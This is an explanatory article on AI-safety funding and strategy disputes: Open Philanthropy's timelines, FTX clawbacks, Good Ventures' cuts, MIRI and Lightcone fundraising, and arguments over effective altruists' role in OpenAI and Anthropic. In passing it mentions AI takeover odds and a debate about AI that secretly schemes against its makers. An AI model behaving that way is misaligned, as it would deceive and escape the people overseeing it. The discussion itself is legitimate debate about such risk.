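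Karnofsky's view of the risk does not fit Yudkowsky's description. In August 2022 he wrote that he had little sympathy for anyone who put the odds of an AI takeover "under 10% or over 90%". A commenter quoted this passage under Yudkowsky's post, and Karnofsky confirmed in the thread that it had been his view for most of the period. He was in charge of the grants, so the person making those decisions had long timelines but did not share Carlsmith's original 5% estimate. This is close to the evidence Yudkowsky asked for, though it depends partly on Karnofsky's memory of his earlier views. Yudkowsky was unimpressed and suspected that "takeover" might include good outcomes. Another commenter thought Karnofsky had clearly meant something catastrophic.

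Yudkowsky also argues that a funder's beliefs can influence work without anyone rejecting a proposal, because applicants learn what the funder wants to hear. A researcher who had been at CHAI while Open Philanthropy supported it agreed that "~30 year median timelines" and about a 10% risk were a fair summary of Open Philanthropy's beliefs around 2020, but thought these beliefs made little difference to its grants for technical research. When the researcher asked someone at Open Philanthropy for an opinion, the person refused to give it, so that grantees would not adapt their work to it. This differs from Yudkowsky's memory of staff telling MIRI which premises to address, but both accounts may be accurate, since different employees could have acted differently.

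The grant records do not support the strongest version of the charge. Open Philanthropy awarded MIRI its largest grant, $7.7 million, in February 2020, seven months before Cotra posted her draft and more than a year before Carlsmith's report. Neither report can have decided that grant or the earlier ones, although the opinions behind the reports may have. In the 2016 review, short timelines had counted against MIRI's mathematical research, so a funder more convinced of short timelines might have given even less for that work.

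These records also can't show that Open Philanthropy's forecasts had no effect on who got money. They list the grants it made, but not the proposals it turned down or the ones people didn't bother to send. Its explanations also became much shorter as its grants to MIRI grew. Yudkowsky's post does not name a grant that Open Philanthropy refused because its timelines were too long. Finding one would require the rejected applications and the staff's notes on them.

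He has a better case about what Open Philanthropy told the public. One commenter remembered a private talk in 2018 at which about two people close to Open Philanthropy took short timelines seriously but insisted on secrecy. They feared that talk of short timelines would convince others that AI was important to get involved in, but not that it was dangerous. Davidson's model, which gave an earlier date, existed as a spreadsheet by December 2021 but came out two months after ChatGPT. An engineer who worked on it attributed the delay to a year of added features, feedback and checks, and said the report was nearly final well before ChatGPT appeared. Donors and students who relied on Open Philanthropy's published forecasts in those years would still have seen a median in the 2050s, while some of its advisers privately expected AI much sooner.

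## What happened to funding for MIRI and rationalist groups after 2022?

Several safety and rationalist groups clearly lost donors after 2022, although the grant records do not show that Open Philanthropy's forecasts cost MIRI any money. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, and its charitable fund closed. Open Philanthropy's main backer, Good Ventures, then stopped funding several subjects, as well as groups tied to the rationalist community. MIRI relied on its savings until late 2025, while Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, warned that it might have to close.

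### FTX's money comes and goes

In 2022 Sam Bankman-Fried and other FTX executives set up the Future Fund and promised to give away hundreds of millions of dollars a year. According to *How FTX's Collapse Impacts AI*, they earmarked $30 million for AI safety. Christiano's Alignment Research Center received $1.25 million and Cornell University $1.5 million. Longterm Wiki's *FTX Collapse Robs Researchers of Funding*, a summary of a press report, puts the fund's total at $132 million across 262 grants.

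FTX went bankrupt that November. Some academics never received grants that its fund had promised them, and some students gave up their PhDs. Open Philanthropy paused most new longtermist grants in response, so for a time groups that had lost FTX grants could not easily turn to this other large funder. Open Philanthropy announced the end of the pause in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*.

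Groups that had already spent their grants risked having to return the money. When a company goes bankrupt, its estate, meaning the people winding it up, can try to recover gifts it made beforehand to repay creditors, even from charities that knew nothing about any fraud. *Thoughts on legal concerns surrounding the FTX situation*, an early discussion on the EA Forum, warned grantees that the estate's lawyers would probably ask for money back. One commenter had heard from other lawyers that a common type of claim was very unlikely to apply to grantees.

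The FTX estate pursued the largest donations first. It collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without going to court, according to the *FTX Examiner Report*, and judged that chasing the smallest gifts would cost more than it recovered. Some groups that had received less than $50,000 still got letters. In a statement preserved by Longterm Wiki, the Alignment Research Center wrote that its $1.25 million morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors and that it intended to return all of it. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) returned all its FTX money after settlement talks.

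FTX's estate sued Lightcone and CFAR, then Lightcone's legal parent, in May 2024 (PacerMonitor, *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al*). According to Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on 'right-wing' conference venue*, the payments at issue included 14 transfers worth $2.9 million and a $1 million deposit for the Rose Garden Inn, the Berkeley hotel that became Lighthaven. The estate called the deposit an unpaid loan and accused CFAR of ignoring its messages for months.

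Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone, denied that FTX money had paid for Lighthaven. He said Lightcone had received about $4 million in grants and had spent nearly all of it before FTX collapsed, mainly on its offices and websites. By his account, he offered the FTX estate a large part of what Lightcone had left, and the estate refused without making a counter-offer.

For most other grantees, the threat of a new claim ended in November 2024. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains that the estate could not bring new claims after that month, except against groups that had agreed to extend the deadline. Until then, a small charity might have had to decide whether to hire staff without knowing whether it would need the money to settle a lawsuit.

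### How one donor came to matter so much

After FTX failed, no other donor in the field was nearly as large as Good Ventures, which gives away Dustin Moskovitz's fortune. Moskovitz said he had been counting on more donors to appear and became "quite fixated" on the problem once FTX was gone.

Habryka thought Open Philanthropy was largely responsible. He had worked for years on the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which distributes Jaan Tallinn's money, and on Lightspeed Grants, which was meant to help other rich people give to similar causes. He said that Open Philanthropy had declined to pay for this work and had discouraged him from doing it. One researcher replied that it seemed natural for Tallinn to pay for such projects himself, since projects funded by Open Philanthropy would not have been independent of it. Moskovitz said he was sorry if Open Philanthropy's staff had discouraged Habryka.

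The movement's own advice had also kept the number of donors low. Several prominent members had discouraged "earning to give" (taking a well-paid job in order to donate), and one of them wrote that he largely regretted doing so. Another commenter noted that grants usually cover only the cost of the work itself, whereas a growing business might spend 20–60% of its budget on sales and marketing. Charities that rely on such grants therefore have little money to spend on finding new donors.

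### What Good Ventures dropped

In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding "a handful of sub-causes", which made up less than 5% of its yearly giving and less than 10% of any one focus area. It said that rapid growth had stretched its leaders too thin and that they wanted to concentrate on work they found more convincing. It added that the decision was not made by Open Philanthropy's staff and was not a judgement on the value of the grantees' work.

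Alexander Berger, Open Philanthropy's chief executive, passed on the news and apologised to the affected groups for the surprise. He said, for example, that his staff had wanted to explore whether "digital minds" might deserve moral concern, but Good Ventures would not fund that work. He called relying so heavily on one funder a structural risk and said his staff would look for other donors. Neither announcement listed every area Good Ventures was leaving, but people in the discussion named wild animals, invertebrates such as farmed shrimp, gene editing and the rationalist community.

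Five per cent of a very large budget can be a small group's entire funding. Habryka estimated that Good Ventures gave about $600 million a year through Open Philanthropy, so the cuts could have come to almost $30 million. Lightcone needed about $3 million in donations for all of 2025.

Moskovitz answered questions about the decision at length on the EA Forum. Many readers concluded that he was protecting his reputation, but he said that explanation was too narrow. He said every grant also used up energy, attention and political influence, which were scarcer for him than money. He felt responsible for whatever his money paid for, and did not want to find out again that he had funded a platform for somebody he loathed.

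Moskovitz gave an example from San Francisco, where many people blamed him for supporting Chesa Boudin, a controversial district attorney. He had not voted for Boudin. In 2019 his foundation had funded unrelated work by a group that later supported Boudin, and explaining this publicly had helped only a little. When someone suggested that Good Ventures could give a lump sum to an independent body and let it decide how to spend the money, Moskovitz said he had once proposed this himself, but his team had persuaded him that critics would still hold him responsible.

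He was more direct about the rationalists. He thought their willingness to judge each of a person's ideas separately had become a "purity test" that drew in people with fringe opinions as long as they were right about something unpopular. He had first tried to avoid only certain grants, but he could not tell in advance which ones he would regret, and he did not trust Open Philanthropy's judgement enough to leave the choice to its staff. He wrote, "I don't want to be responsible for that community anymore", even if supporting it did more good than harm on average.

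### Did the cuts punish speech and association?

Habryka thought the announcement gave readers the wrong idea. He said that Good Ventures had drawn up something closer to a blacklist of ideas and associations, so Lightcone could not get a grant even for work on AI safety, which Good Ventures still considered a priority. If a donor only stops funding a subject, a group that works on several subjects can still get money for the others. He said several Open Philanthropy employees had confirmed his account to him.

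In *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*, a podcast episode its hosts call one-sided, Habryka listed MIRI, CFAR and several summer programmes for gifted students among the projects that could no longer get money. He dated the change to between mid-2023 and early 2024. He said a project now had to be obviously safe for Moskovitz's reputation, because Open Phil's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions. He feared that grantees would learn to avoid odd conclusions and awkward friends without being told to.

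Habryka had a stake in the dispute and labelled part of his account speculation. He also had to correct some of it, including what he said about the Alignment Research Center, which had avoided Open Philanthropy's money because of a conflict of interest and could probably have had more. But Moskovitz's replies support Habryka's central claim. Moskovitz said that "broad strokes" had been necessary because he could not know every grantee, which means that some lost funding because of their associations rather than the quality of their work.

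There is less evidence that Moskovitz meant to punish anyone for speaking. He accepted Habryka's report that the decision was discouraging Open Philanthropy's staff from speaking freely, said he had not intended this, and promised to try to reduce the effect. A donor can refuse to fund a community he dislikes without wanting to silence it. But the refusal may have much the same effect on a group with no other large funder, because its staff must either change what they say or find another funder.

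Some commenters defended the restrictions on other grounds. One thought that giving up some grants would be worthwhile if it gained Open Philanthropy more political influence, since government decisions might matter more than research outside the AI companies. But another commenter, who had worked on policy, thought Open Philanthropy had given up some grants without gaining more influence, because many officials and journalists distrusted it despite its caution.

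### Muehlhauser's correction and the 2025 update

Habryka had also claimed that Open Philanthropy would not fund policy work that was "even slightly right of center", because Moskovitz was a major donor to the Democratic Party. In late 2024 Luke Muehlhauser, who had once run MIRI and now led Open Philanthropy's work on AI policy, publicly corrected this and other beliefs about his team. He agreed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for some kinds of conservative advocacy on AI. But he said the limits were much looser than Habryka claimed, and that his team regularly recommended conservative projects to other donors.

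Muehlhauser said the real shortage was of promising projects, and that millions of dollars, perhaps tens of millions, were available for good ones. He also said his team was willing to work with its critics, and posted examples of its staff and grantees criticising the leading AI companies. A separate discussion, *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, quotes an Open Philanthropy page about building conservative support for foreign aid. That page also counts against the broadest version of Habryka's claim.

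Habryka replied that a recommendation helps a group only if somebody acts on it. He believed Good Ventures still supplied about 95% of the money that Open Philanthropy influenced, and pointed out that outside donors rejected most of the projects Open Philanthropy sent them. Muehlhauser denied the 95% figure, particularly for his own team. They did not agree on a number, partly because it depended on how much credit Open Philanthropy deserved when another donor followed its advice.

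On 1 October 2025 Open Philanthropy updated the original announcement to say that Good Ventures would now consider Open Philanthropy's recommendations on digital minds, a wider range of conservative AI policy work and a few smaller subjects, such as research on humanity's long-term future. The update suggests that Habryka and Muehlhauser had both been partly right. Habryka had said there was a limit on what Good Ventures would consider, and Muehlhauser had predicted that the limit might change. Open Philanthropy did not think the change was very large, because by then it was working with more donors. The update did not mention the rationalist community.

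### MIRI's savings and its new donors

MIRI felt the loss of donors later than Lightcone did, because it had received large gifts in 2020 and 2021 and had not held a fundraiser since 2019. Its spending peaked at $7.7 million in 2020 and fell to $5.4 million in 2022, when it had fewer staff. At the end of 2024 it still had enough money to operate for just over two years, and it put off a planned fundraiser (MIRI 2024).

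The following December, MIRI (2025) announced its first fundraiser since turning from research to campaigning, with a goal of $6 million. It expected to end the year with $10 million and to spend about $8 million in 2026, and it wanted two years' costs in reserve. The Survival and Flourishing Fund promised to match the first $1.6 million in donations. MIRI said it did not know how many of its old supporters would fund the new work.

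The table shows what MIRI raised, according to its *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026). The shares are calculated from those figures.

| Source | Amount | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| About 350 individual donors, December 2025 | $1.8 million | 11% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund match | $1.6 million | 10% |
| Anonymous donor, early 2026 | $2.9 million | 18% |
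| Dustin Moskovitz, early 2026 | $10 million | 61% |

The December campaign raised $3.4 million, MIRI's best result for a fundraiser but only 57% of its goal. More than two-thirds of the individual donations arrived on or after Christmas Day. New donors outnumbered returning ones 195 to 155, though returning donors gave 62% of the money. MIRI was preparing to spend much of 2026 raising more when the two large gifts arrived. It says it has roughly tripled its reserves and can hire with much more confidence.

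Habryka had listed MIRI among the groups that could not get Open Philanthropy's money, and MIRI's co-founder had just accused Open Philanthropy of promoting self-serving beliefs. Moskovitz still gave MIRI more than Open Philanthropy ever had in a single grant, so he probably did not object to blunt warnings about AI as such, at least by 2026. Habryka may still have been right about 2024, because both MIRI's work and public opinion had changed since then. MIRI names Moskovitz himself as the donor, rather than Good Ventures or Coefficient Giving, as Open Philanthropy was called by then.

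About 60% of MIRI's new money, including the gift, came from Moskovitz, who had also supplied most of Open Philanthropy's funding. In 2020, MIRI had likewise expected about 60% of its budget to come from Open Philanthropy. This time MIRI has the money in the bank, so it should have a few years to find another funder if Moskovitz changes his mind again.

### Lightcone asks its readers

Lightcone Infrastructure had no such reserves. In its December 2025 appeal, it reported that it had spent $3.1 million in donations that year, almost exactly what it had received. About $1.7 million of that went to LessWrong and other projects. Lighthaven cost $3.6 million to run and earned $3.2 million. Donors covered the remaining $400,000 and also paid $1 million of mortgage interest left over from 2024.

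Lightcone needed about $2 million for 2026 and hoped for $3 million. If it raised less than $1.4 million, Habryka expected to shut it down, sell Lighthaven and find somewhere to preserve LessWrong's old posts. Advertising could not fund LessWrong, which costs more than $1 million a year to run. The site gets about 20 million page views a year, which would earn about $40,000 at $2 per thousand.

The appeal said that most large funders had stopped giving for political or institutional reasons, not because they thought less of the work. An endorsement it printed from Eli Rose, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving who had worked on earlier grants to Lightcone, supports this. Rose wrote that LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum had been strongly positive for the field and would probably remain so. Lightcone chose which endorsements to print, but it also included a critic who urged readers not to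 donate and accused Habryka of putting personal conflicts above shared goals.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to add 12.5% to the first $2.6 million, a much less generous match than MIRI's. By mid-2026, Lightcone Infrastructure's page on one donation site, *Our 2026 Fundraiser*, showed $1,457,155, just above the level at which Habryka had expected to close. The total may be higher because Lightcone also takes donations elsewhere.

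### Who pays at the end of 2026, and what it means for grantees

Coefficient Giving is still a major funder of AI safety work outside the AI companies. In 2024 Habryka estimated that it spent about $50 million a year on technical research, in a field with total spending of roughly $400 million. Coefficient Giving (2025) lists new partnerships with other donors among its main developments of the previous year, and some grantees now have several large funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences among the research group's backers. If one of them objects to something FAR.AI publishes, the others may continue to fund it.

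Muehlhauser's examples show that groups like these can criticise AI companies and still get Coefficient Giving's support. They probably have more reason to be careful about whom they invite to a conference, or about seeming to belong to the rationalist community.

MIRI and Lightcone have found it easier to get money from Tallinn, who has worried about AI for longer than almost any other large donor, but he is only one donor. Habryka pointed out that when the Alignment Research Center and METR, which tests AI models, avoided Open Philanthropy because of conflicts of interest, they took up much of the money available elsewhere. That left less for groups that Good Ventures would not support.

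Cryptocurrency has made some of the other donors rich. In 2017 an investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum gave MIRI $1.01 million, its largest donation up to then (MIRI 2017). Habryka believed that wealthy donors such as Tallinn and Ethereum's co-founder Vitalik Buterin had come to the field partly because of the strange ideas that Good Ventures was now avoiding. Moskovitz doubted this. Such donors may mind odd opinions less, but their wealth rises and falls with cryptocurrency prices. MIRI suspects that a fall in prices in late 2025 reduced the donations it received.

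Small donors give a group the most freedom, since none of them can close it by leaving, but they also expect to know what they are paying for. When MIRI appealed to readers of the EA Forum, one of them asked for a list of its recent projects, with costs and results. A MIRI employee answered that it preferred donors who would back a series of experiments without a full justification for each, and said that its big research push of 2020 and 2021 had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. A rich donor who already believes in MIRI's work may accept such an answer more readily than a small donor with no ties to the group.

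Anthropic may be the largest new source of funding. It went public in November 2026, so its founders and employees, many of them influenced by effective altruism, can eventually sell their shares and donate the money. Staff usually have to wait some months before selling, so it is too early to tell how much will go to safety groups, or to which ones.

That money could free many groups from their dependence on Good Ventures, but it would make Anthropic a more awkward subject for them. The halt that MIRI campaigns for would probably make Anthropic's shares worth much less. Some shareholders may pay for that campaign anyway, out of conviction, but a group that hopes for their support still has a reason to go easy on Anthropic, even if no donor asks it to.

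## Who helped the AI companies, and who speaks plainly about the risk?

Effective altruists helped start Anthropic, whose shares may soon pay for a large part of AI safety work. Some people at MIRI count that help among the movement's worst mistakes. In spring 2026 Rob Bensinger, who has worked at MIRI for 13 years, argued this on X and added that effective altruists had softened their warnings about AI to keep their influence. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, replied that leading figures had stated the danger openly and that MIRI itself had helped start the AI race.

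### The charges

Bensinger thought effective altruism was only about 55% likely to have had a good effect on AI risk. When asked why, he pointed to the early money and staff it had supplied to two of the leading AI companies. He usually doubts that any one group makes the race much worse, since others might have done the same. But he thought effective altruists had an unusual combination of views and abilities, which made them harder to replace.

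Bensinger also accused Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a group of people around Open Philanthropy of applying two standards of proof. In his view, they carry on with the technical problem unless somebody proves that alignment is unworkable, but assume that an international agreement to slow down will fail unless somebody proves that governments can cooperate. He pointed out that engineers, by contrast, normally expect the builder of a bridge to show that it will stand.

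Alexander answered by quoting Karnofsky and Amodei. Karnofsky had put the chance of doom at 50% on his blog, and had said that if everyone thought as he did, they would probably pause AI development. Amodei had given a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly" and had wished for five to ten more years before artificial general intelligence. Alexander agreed that Open Philanthropy chose its public words carefully. But he thought that if these people had never called every plan except a pause hopeless, it was because they did not believe it.

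He then said that MIRI itself had introduced DeepMind to its funders, got Sam Altman and Elon Musk interested in AI, and told Silicon Valley that superintelligence would be enormously powerful. MIRI had also said that superintelligence would destroy the world, but investors may have paid less attention to that. He complained that MIRI and some campaigners for a pause were sabotaging every other approach to safety to force people into theirs.

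### Corrections and retractions

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who knows many of the people concerned, thought both posts described them badly. In his view, Bensinger lumped Anthropic's leaders together with the researchers who worked on AI risk at Open Philanthropy around 2022, such as Karnofsky, Cotra and Carlsmith. Those researchers had spent years thinking in detail about dangers that nobody could yet observe, so he thought it made no sense to accuse them of refusing to speculate. He also said they had never pressed him to play down his concerns. He thought parts of the accusation were fairer when applied to Anthropic.

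Shlegeris also believed that Amodei puts the risk of catastrophic misalignment below 5%, a figure Shlegeris considered indefensible. The 25% that Alexander quoted is the chance that the future goes very badly, which could also happen if a government or a company used fully obedient AI to rule permanently. Alexander later said he thought Amodei rated that sort of danger quite highly. Someone who hears only "25%" can't tell which disaster Amodei has in mind, and the two call for different precautions.

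Bensinger apologised for sounding harsher than he intended and for seeming to condemn everyone who had worked at Open Philanthropy. He admitted that he had confused a few leaders' current views with older habits in the wider movement, and had made this worse by sarcastically working his criticisms into his summaries of what they believed. He was unsure how to divide the blame among Open Philanthropy, Oxford and MIRI's own circle. But he still called the bet on OpenAI a disaster and thought people around Open Philanthropy had encouraged a culture of caginess.

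Alexander took back his claim that MIRI had a strategy of undermining effective altruists. He had seen several people who did communications work for MIRI attack the movement, and had assumed they spoke for the organisation. Shlegeris thought they were just angry that people disagreed with them, and that MIRI spent almost all its effort on warning people and arguing for a pause. Alexander narrowed his complaint to a few individuals and one campaign group, PauseAI. He stood by his defence of Anthropic, and still preferred to have somebody like Amodei in charge of a leading company.

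Oliver Habryka took Bensinger's side, with reservations. He thought the summaries were somewhat unfair but close to the views of Anthropic's leaders and, as far as he could guess, of the current heads of Coefficient Giving and the Centre for Effective Altruism. He agreed that many people one level below them were more reasonable, but thought this had surprisingly little effect on what the organisations did. He also admitted that he had misread one of Alexander's arguments, but he disagreed with the correct reading too.

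One accusation, about Ajeya Cotra, shows how hard these disputes are to settle. Habryka remembered her saying, some years earlier, things closer to the view that people worried about AI should play down their fears. Shlegeris didn't remember her saying anything like that. A ChatGPT search of her writing found caveats and a worry that a polished report might attract people who wanted to build AI faster, but no clear statement that people should play down their fears. Habryka thought the evidence might be in conversations or private documents, and was only about 75% confident that it was written down at all.

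### How much did each camp help?

Alexander is right that DeepMind met an important investor through MIRI's circle. The institute ran a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, and Peter Thiel was its lead donor. Demis Hassabis, who was starting DeepMind with Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, spoke at the 2010 conference and talked to Thiel about chess at a party connected with it. Thiel's venture fund then invested. Jaan Tallinn, another supporter of the institute, also invested early. But Hassabis already had a company in mind and went to the conference looking for a backer, so the introduction didn't cause DeepMind to exist, though it did make it easier to raise money when few investors took the subject seriously.

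MIRI influenced OpenAI mostly through ideas. In 2023 Altman wrote that Yudkowsky had gotten many people interested in artificial general intelligence, had helped DeepMind get funding and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Bensinger calls this story a myth that people repeat because it is funny, and notes that it suits Altman. Altman's writing from before OpenAI launched is better evidence. In early 2015 he published two blog posts on the dangers of machine intelligence that recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and he thanked Amodei, Karnofsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, for reading drafts. That May, when Google already owned DeepMind, he told Musk in an email that humanity almost certainly could not stop AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to build it first.

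The warnings reached OpenAI's founders, who drew a conclusion that MIRI had not intended. Bensinger says MIRI was privately sceptical of OpenAI at the time, and that people told it to support Altman and Musk because Hassabis could not be trusted. He doubts that MIRI sped up AI on balance, and thinks any such effect was small. Nobody can test this, but the companies might have started without MIRI, since deep learning was improving for reasons unrelated to Yudkowsky.

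Open Philanthropy's part is much better documented. In March 2017 it announced a grant of $30 million to OpenAI, $10 million a year for three years. It said it expected the main benefit to come from the partnership rather than from the work the money paid for. Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board, where he could influence its approach to safety and governance. Open Philanthropy disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its own technical advisers and shared a house with Karnofsky, and that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

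OpenAI's backers had pledged $1 billion, but the nonprofit received only about $130 million in donations. Open Philanthropy's $30 million was nearly a quarter of that. Later investors provided far more, with Microsoft alone investing $1 billion in 2019.

The board seat is a fairer test of the grant, because getting the seat was the grant's purpose. The wiki page *Open Philanthropy* records that the seat later went to Helen Toner, who had worked for Open Philanthropy. In November 2023 she and three other directors dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with them. Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, Altman returned within days, and Toner left the board. The seat may have given safety advocates some influence until then, but not enough to replace the chief executive. Open Philanthropy could have known in 2017 that a grant agreed among housemates and future in-laws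 needed an unusually independent check, though it could hardly have foreseen that a research nonprofit would turn into a company whose staff and investors could overrule its board.

Of the AI companies, Anthropic got the most help from effective altruists. The wiki page *Anthropic* describes its founders as OpenAI safety researchers who "struck out on their own". Tallinn led the company's first funding round, which raised $124 million in May 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz took part. Sam Bankman-Fried led the second, which raised $580 million in April 2022, about $500 million of it from FTX.

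| Company | Help from MIRI's circle | Help from effective altruists |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind, 2010 | A meeting with Thiel; early money from Tallinn | Little, since the movement barely existed |
| OpenAI, 2015 | Ideas that alarmed and attracted its founders | $30 million, a director and many researchers |
| Anthropic, 2021 | Early money from Tallinn | Money from Moskovitz and Bankman-Fried; many of its staff |

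Tallinn belongs in both columns, and so do some of the staff. The table also leaves out the work the staff did at the companies. Participants in these discussions pointed out that safety-minded people did some of OpenAI's best work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, and that alignment researchers helped build WebGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Training a model to follow instructions is safety research, but it also makes the model much easier to sell. One participant argued that people in a field whose "alignment research" leads to perhaps the biggest boost AI has ever had should be suspicious of their own judgement.

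Another participant had counted the effective altruists who work on safety, weighted them by ability, and concluded that about 55% worked at Anthropic. The weighting is one person's opinion, and others doubted the result. But even if the figure were much lower, one company would still employ a large share of the people best placed to criticise it.

### Would it have been better if they had stayed away?

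Alexander imagines what would have happened if safety-minded people had refused to join or found AI companies. Anthropic would not exist, and the race would be between OpenAI, Meta and Musk's company xAI, with safety teams that did little beyond stopping chatbots from saying offensive things. The benefit would be that powerful AI arrived a couple of years later. He thinks this delay would be worthless, because what matters is the time between the public recognizing the danger and the danger arriving, and if AI progress is what alerts the public, slower progress delays both.

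Suppose the public starts to take AI risk seriously in 2026 and dangerous AI arrives in 2029. A two-year delay moves these dates to 2028 and 2031, which still leaves three years to respond. On that assumption, Alexander is right. But some preparation can begin before the public is concerned. If researchers began studying alignment in 2005, they have 24 years in the first case and 26 in the second. A delay also gives people more time to draft treaties in advance and to develop methods for checking whether a country is secretly training a large model.

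Habryka said the 200 or more people worried about AI risk who went to Anthropic could instead have drafted treaties, prepared material for members of Congress and explained the danger to every sort of audience. He assumes that many of them would have been good at this work and that somebody would have paid them. Alexander assumes that Anthropic's example has made its competitors noticeably safer. Both assumptions are plausible, and Alexander's can be at least partly checked.

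In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that many recruits come to Anthropic because of some responsible practice. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this was the reason, and says that after a few have done so, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top", but admits that it works best for a company in the lead and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the rationalist blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) likes the mechanism but worries that applicants will cite whichever practice they think Anthropic wants to hear about. He considers even Anthropic's best practice far from adequate, so he doesn't think spreading it is worth speeding up the race.

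People can also oppose some safety research for reasons unrelated to rivalry. If a company will not release a model until it refuses to help build biological weapons, researchers who solve that problem clear the way for its release, and a flaw nobody had noticed could then cause harm. One participant in the 2026 discussion argued that fixing visible problems can make matters worse in this way. Another replied that companies would probably not wait for a solution to the most dangerous problem, AI that secretly schemes against its makers, so solving it is simply an improvement. Someone who accepts the first argument will criticise colleagues' work in good faith, but the colleagues may well see it as sabotage.

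Habryka has been openly hostile to the effective altruism community. In an earlier discussion, he wrote that he had tried, within reason, to get it to shut down. He had argued for some people to lose their jobs and urged others to reconsider their ties with the movement, though he said most of this was ineffective. He said he had first spent about 40% of his time for a year and a half trying to reform it. Habryka does not work for MIRI, but his comments show that Alexander did not make up the conflict. Habryka could point in turn to Good Ventures, which withdrew money from groups like his.

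### Saying everything or choosing the words

Bensinger argues for plain speech because a society learns about dangers from people who say what they think. When experts hold back part of their opinion for complicated strategic reasons, outsiders don't know which part is missing, so they can't allow for it as easily as they can for a simple motive such as a company's wish for profit. He adds that experts are bad at this strategy and have repeatedly misjudged what politicians and the public were ready to hear. MIRI's staff have found that ordinary people often react to the danger more sensibly than insiders expected.

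He proposes a demanding test of candour: what a company's average statement conveys when each statement is weighted by how prominently the company displays it, rather than the most alarming thing its leader has ever said. A company that mentions catastrophe in one interview and fills its home page with cheerful product news leaves most people thinking that everything is under control. His examples include Amodei telling lawmakers that long-term risks were "abstract and distant" while expecting very powerful AI within years. A similar, older complaint on the EA Forum is that many safety advocates publicly praised companies' "responsible scaling policies", which promise more precautions as models improve, while privately believing that a saner world would stop.

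Muehlhauser makes the best case for the quieter approach, although he also supports the louder one. He lists practical steps governments and companies had taken by early 2025: public institutes that test AI, the European Union's draft code of practice, the companies' scaling policies, and export controls on chips. Most of these came from dozens of people who worked for years out of public view and who need officials and executives to keep talking to them. Alexander adds that he often hears from readers who took AI risk seriously because of how he wrote about it, after the way MIRI presented it had put them off.

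Some of what looks like tactful phrasing may be honest doubt. Muehlhauser says that, judging only by his own reasoning, he has believed since 2010 that if anyone builds superintelligence under conditions like today's, probably everyone dies or loses nearly all power. When he accounts for the thoughtful people who disagree, he is less sure, and he has not always thought this outcome more likely than not. Yudkowsky suspects that such moderate statements reflect what people can say in polite company. Muehlhauser thinks the real disagreement is over how confident anyone can be about a poorly understood technology. Someone who hears "there is a worrying chance" can't tell whether the speaker is being tactful or is unsure. Speakers could help by giving two probabilities, one based on their own reasoning and one that accounts for other people's disagreement, as Muehlhauser comes close to doing.

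MIRI also withholds some information because of the effects it might have. Bensinger mentions, as a point in its favour, that for more than 20 years MIRI has been extremely careful not to publish anything that might help people build AI sooner, and that this has constrained every big project he has seen there. Its rule allows silence about how to build AI but not about how dangerous AI is. That distinction is reasonable, but Alexander's complaint applies to it, because investors who hear that AI could destroy the world also learn that it could be immensely powerful.

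A participant who briefs European ministers' advisers and senior officials thought the argument missed the main problem, which was that most of the policymakers he deals with had never discussed the danger. He guessed that about 2% of them knew enough about it to have an opinion, and that another 10% had heard something, mostly from people who dismissed it. If his experience is typical, having someone talk to policymakers about the risk at all matters more than whether that person is blunt or diplomatic.

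### MIRI's campaign and its book

MIRI had reached a wide public before it formally changed its priorities. In March 2023 Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that governments should shut down all large AI training runs, and that an international agreement should be enforceable by an airstrike on a rogue data centre if necessary. The AI companies had said nothing like this in their public statements. In January 2024 MIRI put policy and public communication ahead of research, and it then gave most of its effort to persuading governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

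The campaign's main product is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published in September 2025. It puts Yudkowsky's case to general readers, stressing that developers grow AI systems through training rather than design them, and so cannot choose the aims that result. The title's claim applies to AI built with present methods or anything like them. Yudkowsky and Soares want a treaty that would put powerful AI chips under international monitoring, and suggest that nobody should be allowed to keep more than eight of the best chips of 2024 without monitoring.

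Effective altruists were divided. William MacAskill wrote a short, critical review, saying he had hoped to see the old arguments revised to account for recent machine learning and objections to them, but had not. Bensinger criticised the review, and Shlegeris then asked him whether he had really not understood that MacAskill worries about an AI takeover and wants to prevent it, including through regulation. According to their conversation, which Bensinger later posted in *All of RobBensinger's Comments + Replies*, he had relied mostly on the review, which mentioned governance only briefly. The review was about the quality of an argument, but Bensinger had read it as evidence of what MacAskill wanted governments to do.

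Others defended the book against the charge that MIRI attacks its allies. A participant close to PauseAI's British branch noted that the book describes as heroes the researchers who try to understand the inner workings of neural networks, even though it expresses doubt that they will succeed in time. Muehlhauser thought that people who believe something like the book's title should argue for it "loudly and repeatedly", because the greatest obstacle to reducing the risk was a lack of political will. Habryka said that many people he and Alexander both respected had recently come to think the field had put far too little into such direct advocacy.

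The evidence that the book changed policy is thin. Of all the policymakers known to the man who briefs European officials, only Lord Clement-Jones, a British peer who was probably already sympathetic, had ever brought it up. Sales measure only how many people bought the book, and an opinion poll taken after September 2025 would also reflect a year of startling progress in AI. To separate the book's effect from the effect of that progress, someone would have to compare similar people who had and had not encountered its argument.

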